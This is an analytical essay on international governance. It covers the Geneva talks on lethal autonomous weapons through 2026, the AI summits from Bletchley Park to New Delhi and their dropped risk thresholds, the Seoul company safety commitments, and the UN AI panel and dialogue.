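Talks that have produced a weak agreement can also look the same for years, whether or not they will lead to rules. In early 1986, before American industry changed its position, the ozone talks had produced a promise to cooperate on research and a plan to meet again. An observer trying to predict what would follow would have learned more from the EPA's court deadlines and DuPont's plans than from the convention.

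## Talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, 2014 to 2026

Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons began discussing autonomous weapons in May 2014, and in November 2026 they agreed to extend the talks until 2028. The convention can produce binding rules, unlike the UN Forum on Forests, but its members can't adopt them by vote the way the IMO's members can.

### What an autonomous weapon is

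An autonomous weapon selects its targets using sensors and a stored description of what to hit. A News explains that the operator may not know exactly what the weapon will strike, or when and where. A drone whose pilot chooses each target remotely is not autonomous in this sense.

The definition covers some old weapons. Since around 1980, navies have used guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the 1990s, circles until it detects a radar and then dives into it. Few people want to ban the naval guns. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) therefore wants to ban only autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people, and to restrict the rest.

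The convention has 128 members. Its rules on particular weapons are in separate protocols, and each protocol binds only the states that accept it. A government that dislikes a proposed protocol can stay out of it, but the consensus rule also lets that government block its adoption. It may want to do so because a rule that most states accept puts pressure on those outside.

Consensus has not always prevented early action. ICRC (2026) points out that members banned blinding lasers before their use became widespread. When they did so in 1995, few armies had much use for a weapon designed to blind people permanently, and the Pentagon had renounced such lasers a few weeks earlier. Armies have stronger reasons to want autonomous weapons. For example, a drone that chooses its own targets can keep attacking when the enemy jams its radio link.

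### Six mandates

France, which chaired the convention's annual meeting in 2013, proposed the first talks. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces how three informal meetings led to a formal "group of governmental experts", which any member can join. The main mandates were:

| Decided | What members agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Hold informal meetings |
| 2016 | Set up the expert group to build on those meetings |
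| 2018 | Continue the discussions |
| 2021 | "Consider proposals and elaborate" possible measures, in ten days of meetings in 2022 |
| 2023 | "Formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", by the end of 2026 |
| 2026 | Elaborate an instrument by consensus and recommend its legal status, by 2028 |

The wording gets closer to a treaty, but none of these mandates settled whether there would be one.

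In 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a binding instrument to keep "meaningful human control" over the critical functions of weapons, while France and Germany suggested a non-binding declaration. Governments in the talks accepted neither proposal. Human Rights Watch's *Majority call for a new ban treaty to retain human control* (2018) named Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States as strongly opposed to any new measure. That November governments extended the talks but gave them less time and no clear objective, according to a campaign press release, Future of Life Institute's *Handful of Countries* (2018).

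By 2021, 40 countries were calling for new law. Human Rights Watch (2021) held Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for stopping negotiations. The United States proposed spending two years on a voluntary code of conduct, so not every opponent of a treaty favored doing nothing. The proposal won little support, and campaigners rejected voluntary measures because they thought these would open the way to widespread use of the weapons.

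The 2023 mandate was the group's first to run for three years. Two weeks earlier, 164 states had backed the first resolution on autonomous weapons in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, claimed in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* that the long mandate was meant to keep work from developing in the Assembly. The timing fits that claim, but a long mandate could also help negotiators. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, said it allowed them to concentrate on a tangible result, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*.

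They did not get much time together. The group held 30 days of formal meetings in three years, supplemented by informal consultations.

### What the experts agreed in September 2026

On the night of 4 September 2026 the group adopted a set of elements that a future instrument could contain. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript, records In den Bosch describing them to a preparatory meeting the following week. The elements characterise lethal autonomous weapons and confirm that the laws of war apply to them. They also call for human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk, and clear responsibility for what the weapons do.

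The group reached consensus partly by deleting material from its text. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that certain states, including Russia and the United States, insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final text no longer mentioned design and development, ethics, or whether a system is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. A reference to international law as a whole became one to the laws of war alone. Austria complained that a few delegations had made "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute.

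Even so, the delegations had agreed on more than further talks. After years of arguing about what an autonomous weapon is, they now had a common description of one. Seventy-six states said they were ready to negotiate a binding instrument, including 70 members of the convention, about 55 per cent of its membership. Austria warned that another mandate for discussion would not resolve any of the remaining disputes.

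### The conference of November 2026

The convention's members hold a review conference every five years. Before this one, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating binding rules. The meeting opened on 16 November and stalled at once because Russia objected to letting observers, including the EU and campaign groups, join the debate. Without an agreed agenda, members held most of the week's discussions in private.

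The participants disagreed about how long the negotiations should last, as well as about the law. The ICRC and campaigners wanted one year and the United States proposed five, according to HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. France sought a compromise combining binding and voluntary provisions.

A draft late in the week would have launched negotiations on a "framework protocol", mainly to write down how existing law applies to autonomous weapons and to add rules where appropriate. One diplomat told the AFP news agency that only one delegation was actively opposing a process focused on negotiation. But Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said "Nobody's innocent", suggesting that other countries were behind Russia (HeadTopics, *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*).

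The United Kingdom, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey all preferred a non-binding agreement, according to *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report by Antena 3 based on the Guardian's coverage. Diplomats accused Russia of bad faith and praised the Americans for seeking consensus, although the United States did not want a binding treaty either. Russia attracted most of the blame, as Zangl and colleagues would expect for a state that openly blocks a decision. Its behaviour also meant that governments with similar views did not have to defend their position, so the forum may have given them more cover than it gave Russia.

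Members reached agreement before dawn on Saturday 21 November. Julien Thöni, the conference's Swiss president, said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak. Members chose "elaborate" instead, the Associated Press reported in *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

The verb "elaborate" matters less than the argument over it suggests. In 2019, at Russia's initiative, the UN General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, which the Assembly adopted five years later. The cybercrime negotiators knew they were writing a treaty, whereas the weapons experts have to elaborate an "instrument" by consensus and will recommend only in 2028 whether it should become a binding protocol. Both camps can say they kept their position, as with the forest forum's compromise about the "parameters of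 a mandate".

Leaving the text's legal status undecided until the end may also weaken its wording. Governments usually accept stricter wording in a voluntary document than in a treaty. If they don't know which they are writing, the cautious ones will treat every sentence as a possible legal duty, and the group could end up with a text that is both weakly worded and non-binding.

A binding protocol could also require little new of governments, if it only restated their existing duties. A News reports that the instrument will address how to apply and implement the laws of war, "alongside other possible measures".

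Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the decision a significant achievement and also said people could see the glass as half full or half empty. Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted members to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted that members had not agreed to "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International said the mandate amounted to "pushing the can down the road for two more years", and Stop Killer Robots called it watered down.

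According to A News, Thöni stressed that members had agreed to start elaborating an instrument after more than ten years of discussion. That goes beyond the 2023 mandate, which asked only for elements of an instrument. But the charge of delay is also fair, since the experts had already agreed on elements and most members were ready to negotiate from them. Meyer had insisted during the talks that countries could not leave "with empty hands". His remark fits Dimitrov's idea that governments keep a process going because they feel that any institution is better than none. However, supporters of a treaty might also have accepted the mandate because it was the best they could get.

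### The case that existing law is enough

Russia and the United States argue that new binding rules are unnecessary because existing law already applies. Whatever weapon they use, armies must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. A commander who releases a weapon that can't distinguish a bus from a tank breaks these rules.

Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing reason for preventive restrictions and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. It also saw big advantages in the weapons. Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021) reports that the United States has also pointed to possible benefits such as precision. If a machine identifies targets more accurately than a frightened soldier, a ban could lead to more civilian deaths.

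The argument is weaker against specific limits than against a total ban, which neither the ICRC nor Stop Killer Robots is now asking for. In den Bosch told Reuters, in The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, that the laws of war place duties on states and individuals, and that some governments think this leaves a gap in accountability when a machine chooses the target. If an officer activates a weapon after a reasonable check and it kills a family an hour later, the officer may not have intended or foreseen the deaths, and the programmer may never have known where the weapon would be used. General rules don't set limits on how long a weapon may run unsupervised, or over how large an area.

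States also signed the blinding laser protocol even though general law already forbade unnecessary suffering, so they have previously thought it worth adding a specific rule to a general one.

### Did the talks hold back national limits?

In the spring of 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked every government to declare a national moratorium on autonomous weapons until states had agreed on an international framework. None of the leading military powers did. In November the convention's members agreed to hold talks, so a critic could say that governments chose talks over a moratorium.

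American policy is the main evidence against the view that the Geneva talks gave governments cover for not acting. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, a year before governments agreed to hold the talks. It requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces use them. The Pentagon revised the directive in 2023 and kept both requirements.

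The directive bans no type of weapon, officials can waive the review in an emergency, and any later administration can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. But it shows that the United States adopted some limits before the Geneva talks began and kept them afterwards. There is little reason to think the United States would have adopted a ban without the talks, since American officials feared falling behind Russia and China and said openly that they saw advantages in the technology.

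European governments took small steps on their own. The regulation for the EU's defence research fund, adopted in 2021, bars funding for lethal autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control over strikes on people. France's defence minister said in 2019 that her country would refuse to let a fully autonomous machine make life-and-death decisions. Governments gave up little by making these commitments, because few European officers wanted such weapons.

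The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closer to giving governments cover. It exempts military systems, and its preamble justifies this partly by calling international law the "more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force. EU lawmakers cited international law as a reason not to regulate when talks in Geneva on what that law should require had already gone on for ten years. But the preamble also cites the EU treaty, which leaves national security to member states, and those states would almost certainly have insisted on the exemption even without the talks.

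Displacement seems more likely among governments that support a treaty. Belgium banned anti-personnel landmines by national law in 1995 and cluster munitions in 2006, in each case about two years before an international ban. On autonomous weapons, its parliament passed a resolution in 2018, which has less force than a law. Austria told the September meeting that states needed to avoid "a myriad of national approaches", because these could undermine international law. A government that believes this has a sincere reason to delay national legislation while it works for a treaty.

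Belgium may have legislated less for other reasons. A lethal autonomous weapon is harder to define than a landmine, and negotiators took until 2026 to agree on a definition. A Belgian ban would also do little to restrain the countries that build most of these weapons.

### How supporters got round the convention before

The convention has failed to produce strong rules before, and twice its members negotiated a treaty elsewhere. In 1996 they tightened the limits on landmines but would not ban the weapons. That October Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, invited governments to return to Ottawa within 14 months to sign a ban. They negotiated outside the convention, under rules that let a two-thirds majority decide, and rejected American requests for exceptions. Governments from 122 countries signed the treaty in December 1997.

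Talks on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, followed a similar course. In November 2006, the convention's members could not agree on a mandate to negotiate binding limits, so Norway announced separate talks. In May 2008, 107 countries meeting in Dublin adopted a text banning the weapons. In both cases, supporters had a treaty text about a year and a half after the failure in Geneva.

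Members of the convention continued to discuss cluster munitions anyway. In 2011 the United States backed a weaker protocol that would have allowed many of them. About 50 countries opposed it, mostly because it would have legitimised weapons that a stronger treaty had just banned. Because the convention required consensus, their opposition blocked the protocol and protected the stronger treaty.

The United States, Russia and China joined neither ban. Even so, members of the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines, and legal trade in mines has almost ended. The treaties have done less to restrain the governments outside them. Russia has used both weapons extensively in Ukraine, and the United States has supplied Ukraine with both.

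These treaties support the claim that a forum can hinder the making of rules. The convention's members had the expertise and the power to ban both weapons, but governments got the bans by negotiating outside the convention. The failures in Geneva still helped, because undecided governments learned from them that waiting for consensus would not work.

### Why they have not left this time

In den Bosch warned in March 2026 that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty if the Geneva talks failed. Human Rights Watch had already called for one in 2021. Costa Rica hosted a regional conference on autonomous weapons in 2023 and Austria a larger one in 2024, but neither opened treaty negotiations.

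One obstacle to a treaty is that the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Japan, which all joined both earlier bans, preferred a non-binding text in November 2026. Without them, a treaty would include few of the countries that develop autonomous weapons. A country that gives up landmines can at least clear its own fields and stop injuring its own people, but giving up autonomous weapons it never had would not make its people safer from other countries' weapons.

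European governments have also become more worried about giving up weapons that Russia keeps. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have withdrawn from the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia. The countries whose membership would matter most are therefore less likely to join an autonomous weapons treaty without Russia.

The Geneva talks probably explain part of the delay. Supporters of new rules have had a new mandate to work with each time the old one ran out, and recently they have had reasons for hope. The number of states ready to negotiate rose from over 40 to over 70 in a single week in March 2026, according to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF). Leaving would have meant abandoning a text that was improving in some respects and a forum that included every major military power. Russia has encouraged them to stay, calling the convention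 the best possible platform and saying that discussing the subject elsewhere would be "counterproductive". A state that opposes new rules has an interest in keeping the talks where it has a veto, but the United Kingdom also described the convention as "uniquely suited" to the work.

If the talks have displaced anything, it is most likely a treaty among willing states. Nobody can say how much such a treaty would have achieved. It would probably have limited few weapons at first, because the main developers would not have joined, but it might have made the use of autonomous weapons less acceptable, as the landmine treaty seems to have done for landmines for a time.

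### The General Assembly as another route

Supporters have meanwhile built a second track at the UN General Assembly in New York, where a majority can decide and states outside the convention (the CCW) can take part. A report by the secretary-general followed the 2023 resolution, as did informal consultations in May 2025. Mirjana Spoljaric, the ICRC's president, told governments there to start negotiations "in the United Nations, in the CCW, and in other settings", according to the ICRC's *Preserving human control over the use of force*.

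In October 2026, 163 states in the Assembly's disarmament committee voted for a resolution calling for negotiations. The five that voted against it were the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. China was among nine that abstained, but a month later in Geneva it said it supported a new protocol, or was at least ready to accept one, according to Antena 3.

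The Assembly has not opened treaty negotiations. Its pressure may have helped in Geneva, where members adopted stronger mandates within weeks of its votes in 2023 and 2026, much as the EU's threat to charge foreign airlines seems to have worked on ICAO. But the weapons mandates were due for renewal in those months anyway, so the votes may have contributed little.

The Assembly could go further. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade. Its supporters took the finished text to the Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons have no finished text, and their majority is less solid than the October vote suggests. In that vote 163 countries backed negotiations, but Stop Killer Robots counted just over 95 in favour of a treaty at the November conference. Governments that want talks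 but have not committed themselves to a treaty can now say they are waiting for the experts' recommendation in 2028.

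## The AI summits, from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Unlike the weapons talks in Geneva, the AI summits have no founding treaty and no mandate with a known end date. Each host chooses the topics and leads the drafting of the final text, and no permanent staff track what governments promised at the previous summit.

It helps to follow one question through the series: how dangerous must a frontier system be before nobody should build or release it?

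### What became of the thresholds

The first summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, brought together the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China. They warned in their declaration (AI Safety Summit, 2023) that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They neither set nor promised a threshold. They resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks, partly by building a shared scientific understanding of them. They also planned "respective risk-based policies across our countries", so the declaration gave no government a reason to wait for the others.

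Ministers at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 went further by planning to identify thresholds at which a system's risks "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations", and to define the capabilities that could create such risks. China attended the ministerial session but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

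The promise governments made in Seoul was weaker than press coverage suggested. They had only "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit of February 2025, and did not commit to agreeing on anything there. But Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* reported a commitment to shared thresholds, and Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* ran the subheading "AI Risk Thresholds to Be Decided in France".

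Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, said in the UK government press release that governments would set thresholds at which risks become severe, and companies would set thresholds beyond which they would not release a model. A severe risk may be acceptable if the safeguards are good enough, so a government can define one without saying what it would forbid, which leaves companies to decide the harder question of when to stop.

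Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the first day of the Seoul summit. The full text is in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, under the title *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company committed to publishing a safety framework by the Paris summit, with thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately reduced. In the extreme, a company would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds.

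Governments delivered no thresholds in Paris. The signatories of the AI Action Summit (2025) statement praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there", but did not mention the proposals ministers had planned in Seoul. The only AI risks they named were to information integrity. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) shows that EU officials were already preparing to endorse the text as a non-binding instrument six days before the summit opened.

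France and India, which co-chaired the summit, had also run a working group on AI governance for seven months beforehand. It included 29 states and 23 companies and other organisations. Its task was much broader than proposing a threshold. Its chairs, Singh and Verdier, write in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that it aimed to find points of consensus and map what AI governance needed.

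Experts discussed risk thresholds in Paris at a session held by the UK's AI Security Institute and the OECD. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a blog post about the session, explains why they are hard to set. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for a frontier model with much confidence, because the model is new, can do many different things and has few past accidents to learn from. Some participants objected that nuclear power was also new when people started discussing thresholds for it.

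Many developers use thresholds based on a model's capabilities rather than the probability of harm, because capabilities are easier to test. A company can test whether a model gives a novice useful help with a biological weapon without estimating how likely someone is to build one with it. Even so, the blog post ended with unanswered questions, including what anyone should do when a model crosses a threshold.

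Governments did not return to the subject in New Delhi in February 2026. The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) uses the word "voluntary" ten times and does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". Its endorsers recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures".

Companies also made new promises there, according to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*. They would publish anonymised findings on how people use AI by the next summit, and improve tests of how models perform in different languages and cultures. Both promises are useful, but neither helps anyone decide when to stop developing a model.

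| Summit | What governments agreed on thresholds | Position of the US, UK and China |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Nothing | All three signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | To aim for proposals before Paris | US and UK signed |
| Paris, February 2025 | Nothing | China signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Nothing | All three signed |

### From safety to investment

Britain named its meeting the AI Safety Summit, France chose AI Action Summit, and India chose AI Impact Summit. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the New Delhi summit as a "decisive shift" from theoretical hazards to spreading AI's benefits. But the shift had begun in Seoul, where ministers gave innovation and inclusivity the same priority as safety.

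One reason is that more countries took part. Eighty-seven countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, compared with 28 at Bletchley Park, and few of the newcomers have frontier developers. A government that can't influence when an American company releases a model may reasonably care more about whether its hospitals and schools can afford one.

Hosts also wanted investment. Just before the Paris summit, Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of planned investment in French AI. After the New Delhi summit, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called it a "grand success" and said it had brought in more than $250 billion in infrastructure commitments, according to NewsX (2026). Strict language about when companies must not release a model would have fit poorly with these announcements.

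Hosts tend to describe their summits as successes. Six months after Bletchley Park, Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said it had been "a great success", and his government called the company commitments a "world first". South Korea's science minister was confident that the commitments would become best practice across the industry. India's state broadcaster presented the New Delhi Declaration as a "significant milestone" (News On AIR, *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). Switzerland will host the next summit in June 2027, and its minister Albert Rösti was already convinced in September 2026 that it would succeed (Netzwoche, *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel*, 2026).

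Some of this praise is deserved. But a host that proposed a threshold would probably have lost signatures, and neither France nor India had much to gain by drawing attention to a promise governments had made in Seoul and not kept. A permanent secretariat might at least have put the missing proposals on the agenda.

### Why two governments refused to sign in Paris

Fifty-eight countries, including China, signed the Paris statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not, according to Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025). A British government spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity about global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. US Vice-President JD Vance told the summit he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and warned that too much regulation could kill the industry.

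The British explanation sounds like a complaint that the statement was too weak, and on frontier risks it was. But the United Kingdom then endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which has less on global governance and doesn't mention national security either. Many critics suspected that the British government wanted to stay close to Washington, which it denied. We don't know which consideration mattered most, but the stated reasons can't be the whole explanation unless the government lowered its standards within a year.

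The American position looks more consistent. Washington seems willing to sign a summit declaration as long as the text doesn't point towards international control. In Paris the signatories reaffirmed their commitment to start a UN scientific panel and a UN dialogue on AI. The New Delhi declaration mentions neither and includes a promise to respect national sovereignty. MeriTalk's *US Backs New Delhi AI Pact Emphasizing Innovation, Voluntary Safeguards* (2026) describes the American signature as part of a wider move towards voluntary safety measures and faster innovation.

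The change of US administration in January 2025 probably also explains part of what happened to the thresholds. The administration that signed in Seoul had left office three weeks before the Paris summit. The other signatories could have continued without the United States, but the thresholds must have seemed less worth the effort when the country with most of the leading developers would not accept them.

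### Deferral or abandonment?

Ministers deferred the thresholds in Seoul, but in Paris governments dropped them as an item for ministers, without postponing them to New Delhi or having to announce that they had given up on them.

This may have given governments more cover than an open failure would have. No state was blamed for blocking a threshold in Paris, because none was up for negotiation and 27 countries and the EU had made the promise jointly. A minister from any of them could have attended the next two summits without being asked about it.

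Some officials kept working on the subject. The OECD ran an expert survey and a public consultation on thresholds, and government institutes continued to test models for the dangerous capabilities that ministers had listed in Seoul. If ministers return to thresholds, they will have better material than they had in 2024. "Abandonment" is a fair description of what happened to the promise that had a deadline, but it is too strong for the work as a whole.

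It is harder to show that the summits displaced national rules. The most plausible example is the United Kingdom, which started the series. A week before Bletchley Park, Sunak said his government would not rush to regulate, because it made little sense to write laws for something people did not yet fully understand. He proposed more research instead, including a new government institute to test models. The White House took a similar position on climate in the 1980s.

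Sunak's government ruled out new AI legislation for the time being in a March 2023 white paper, before it announced the Bletchley summit in June. The summit therefore gave it cover for a decision it had already made. The next British government promised a bill on the most powerful models, but the bill stalled. Showing that the summits contributed to the delay would require separate evidence.

### How far companies kept the Seoul commitments

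The companies did better than the governments at meeting the Paris deadline. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, keeps a list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which soon after the summit included frameworks from ten of the original sixteen signatories. METR (2025) noted that IBM and Samsung had published similar documents. That left four companies that had not done what they promised: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and China's Zhipu. Elon Musk's xAI had published only a draft, which it did not finish until August 2025.

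The commitments can't have prompted all twelve documents. Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind released its own a few days before the Seoul summit. But Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and several others published theirs in the ten days or so before the Paris summit or as it opened, so the deadline probably made a difference. More organisations had signed up by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

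METR looked for four components in the frameworks, and together they show how one is meant to work:

1. The company names a capability that would create a severe risk, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon. This is the capability threshold.
2. It decides how well it must protect the model's weights, because anyone who steals them can run the model without its safeguards.
3. It decides which measures must stop users from getting at the dangerous capability.
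4. It says under what conditions it will halt its deployment plans if the capability appears before the protections are ready.

These documents have changed what companies do. In 2025, without needing a new law, several developers added extra safeguards to models they released because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

The commitments are weak because each company sets its own threshold, tests its own model and judges whether its safeguards are good enough. It should take advice from trusted outsiders, including its home government, but only "as appropriate". It may also change its approach if it publishes its reasons. Suppose a company has promised to halt at a certain capability, and its next model reaches that point while a competitor is about to release something similar. The company could raise the threshold, say publicly that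 the science had changed, and still claim to have kept its word.

It is also hard to prove that a company has broken a promise. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of violating the Seoul commitments because it had released its model Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published details of its safety tests only weeks later. Google said it was honouring its commitments. Both sides had a case, because the commitments require companies to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limitations but don't say how soon after a release, and nobody had the authority to settle the dispute.

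### The report that came out of Bletchley Park

The British government told Parliament that the first summit would produce a "State of the Science" report led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist. This became the International AI Safety Report. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit, the first full report in January 2025, and the second in February 2026.

The International AI Safety Report summarises research on what general-purpose AI can do, what harm it might cause and how well safeguards work, but does not recommend policies. Governments nominate members of an advisory panel, but the experts who write the report decide what goes in it. Unlike the IPCC's summaries, it does not need governments' approval, so it can come out faster and no delegation can remove a finding it dislikes. But governments can also more easily ignore findings they never approved.

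Defenders of the summits argue that countries need shared evidence before they set limits. Countries that disagree about whether a danger is real are unlikely to agree on a limit, and a limit based on poor evidence may ban harmless systems or miss dangerous ones. The ozone treaty is their best precedent.

The first full edition of Bengio's report called the problem with this argument an "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities can advance so quickly that governments that wait for strong proof of a risk may have no time left to respond. Governments that act early may adopt measures that prove unnecessary, and better evidence helps only with this second problem.

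The order of events also weakens the defenders' case. Governments had much more evidence in February 2026 than in November 2023, including two full reports. If a lack of evidence had been the main obstacle, their declarations should have become more specific about frontier risks. Instead the declarations became vaguer, and by New Delhi they no longer contained the word "risk". Shared evidence may be necessary for rules, but something else was keeping governments from using the evidence they had.

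### Institutes that test but do not decide

The United Kingdom launched what it called the world's first AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley Park summit, where the United States announced its own. Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada followed. The British institute tests some frontier models before release, when companies give it access. It can tell a company its findings but cannot stop the release.

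Governments at the AI Seoul Summit (2024) also agreed to promote cooperation between AI safety institutes. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco that November, with ten members. In February 2025 the British institute replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security", and in June the American one was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December the network was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

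The new name describes the work fairly well. In their first joint exercise, in 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same Meta model and learned that small differences in method could change the results. For a second exercise, members put harmful requests to two openly available models in ten languages. The models' safeguards tended to work somewhat less well in other languages than in English, which a company that tests mainly in English could easily miss. A third exercise examined data leaks, fraud and cyberattacks involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools. The testers found that they needed to study each step an agent took, because its final result could mislead them.

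None of this gives governments a threshold for when a model is too dangerous to release. But as the experts in Paris pointed out, a threshold is useful only if someone can measure whether a model has reached it. A shared threshold would be useless if a model passed in Singapore and failed in London because the two institutes ran the test differently. The network is slowly working out how to measure models consistently, but it depends on a budget and access that governments and companies can withdraw.

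### Steps towards rules, or substitutes for them?

Many who welcomed the Seoul commitments expected rules to follow. The UK government collected their reactions in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. Bengio said the voluntary commitments would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, thought they helped lay the foundation for domestic regulation. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, called it vital to get international agreement on red lines.

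They were partly right about domestic regulation. In 2025 California required the largest developers by law to publish a safety framework and follow it. Legislators probably would not have written that requirement so quickly if a dozen companies had not already shown that it was practical. The companies' voluntary promise was a step towards this rule, though a state legislature made the rule rather than a summit.

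At the summits, the companies' commitments look more like a substitute for government action. In Seoul, companies were to set their thresholds while governments worked on theirs. Governments then dropped that work, and in New Delhi they treated industry's voluntary measures as a contribution to security in their own right. Bengio had seen the commitments as incomplete without regulation, but voluntary measures were now most of what governments had to offer on the subject.

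These two findings are compatible, because the same framework can help a legislature that wants to act and excuse a government that doesn't. They also suggest a rough test for future commitments. Companies' promises are more likely to lead to action if governments set a date for their own part and make someone responsible for reporting on it. The Seoul ministers set a date but made no one responsible for reporting.

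### What Geneva is due to take up

The next summit will be in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Its two priorities are AI as a driver of prosperity and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use", according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). Safety is back in the programme, but the announced priorities do not include thresholds. Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* puts the cost at about 6 million Swiss francs and gives the motto as "Bridging Innovation and Trust".

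Swiss officials also want to establish "stable and effective processes" for global discussions of AI governance, as Rediff's *Switzerland To Lead Global AI Governance Discussions In 2027* (2026) reports. These processes could address the series' lack of follow-up or just make the discussions last longer, depending on whether they require reporting on earlier promises.

Some governments have started to raise frontier risks outside the summits. By late 2026, 32 countries and the European Commission had signed a call by Norway and Finland for the control of frontier models, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. Macron, who had hosted the summit at which the Seoul deadline passed, launched another call on 9 November, which 17 countries and 10 developers supported. It covers independent evaluations and ways to shut models down, but the French announcement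 gave no timetable or penalties, as Libnanews' *Sicurezza internazionale dell’AI* (2026) notes.

Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of the Swiss parliament, wants the Geneva summit to produce an international basis for dealing with extreme risks, as he wrote in Inside IT's *Parldigi direkt* in November 2026. He and colleagues from every parliamentary group have asked the Swiss government for more ambition and money, and it supports their motion after initial hesitation. His model is Basel, where banking supervisors have negotiated common standards for about fifty years. Those standards are not legally binding, but governments write them into national law. A similar body for AI could therefore set a threshold without any power to enforce it, as long as the countries with frontier developers were willing to write that threshold into their own laws.

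## The United Nations panel and dialogue on AI

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote a four-page resolution that set up a scientific panel on AI and an annual meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The resolution gave neither body the power to make rules. The AI summits, by contrast, have no founding document that could be used to hold their hosts to account.

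In September 2024, an advisory body appointed by António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, recommended a panel and a policy dialogue on AI, but not an agency with enforcement powers. Opponents of regulation therefore did not have to arrange for the UN's AI bodies to lack such powers. That same month, governments promised in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital policy, to create the panel and the dialogue.

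### What Resolution 79/325 allows

Resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives the panel 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They must produce one report a year that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so they may describe what a policy would do but not tell governments to adopt it. They work from existing research and have no mandate to test models. No clause lets governments approve or amend the report, though they can question the panel's co-chairs in the Assembly up to twice a year.
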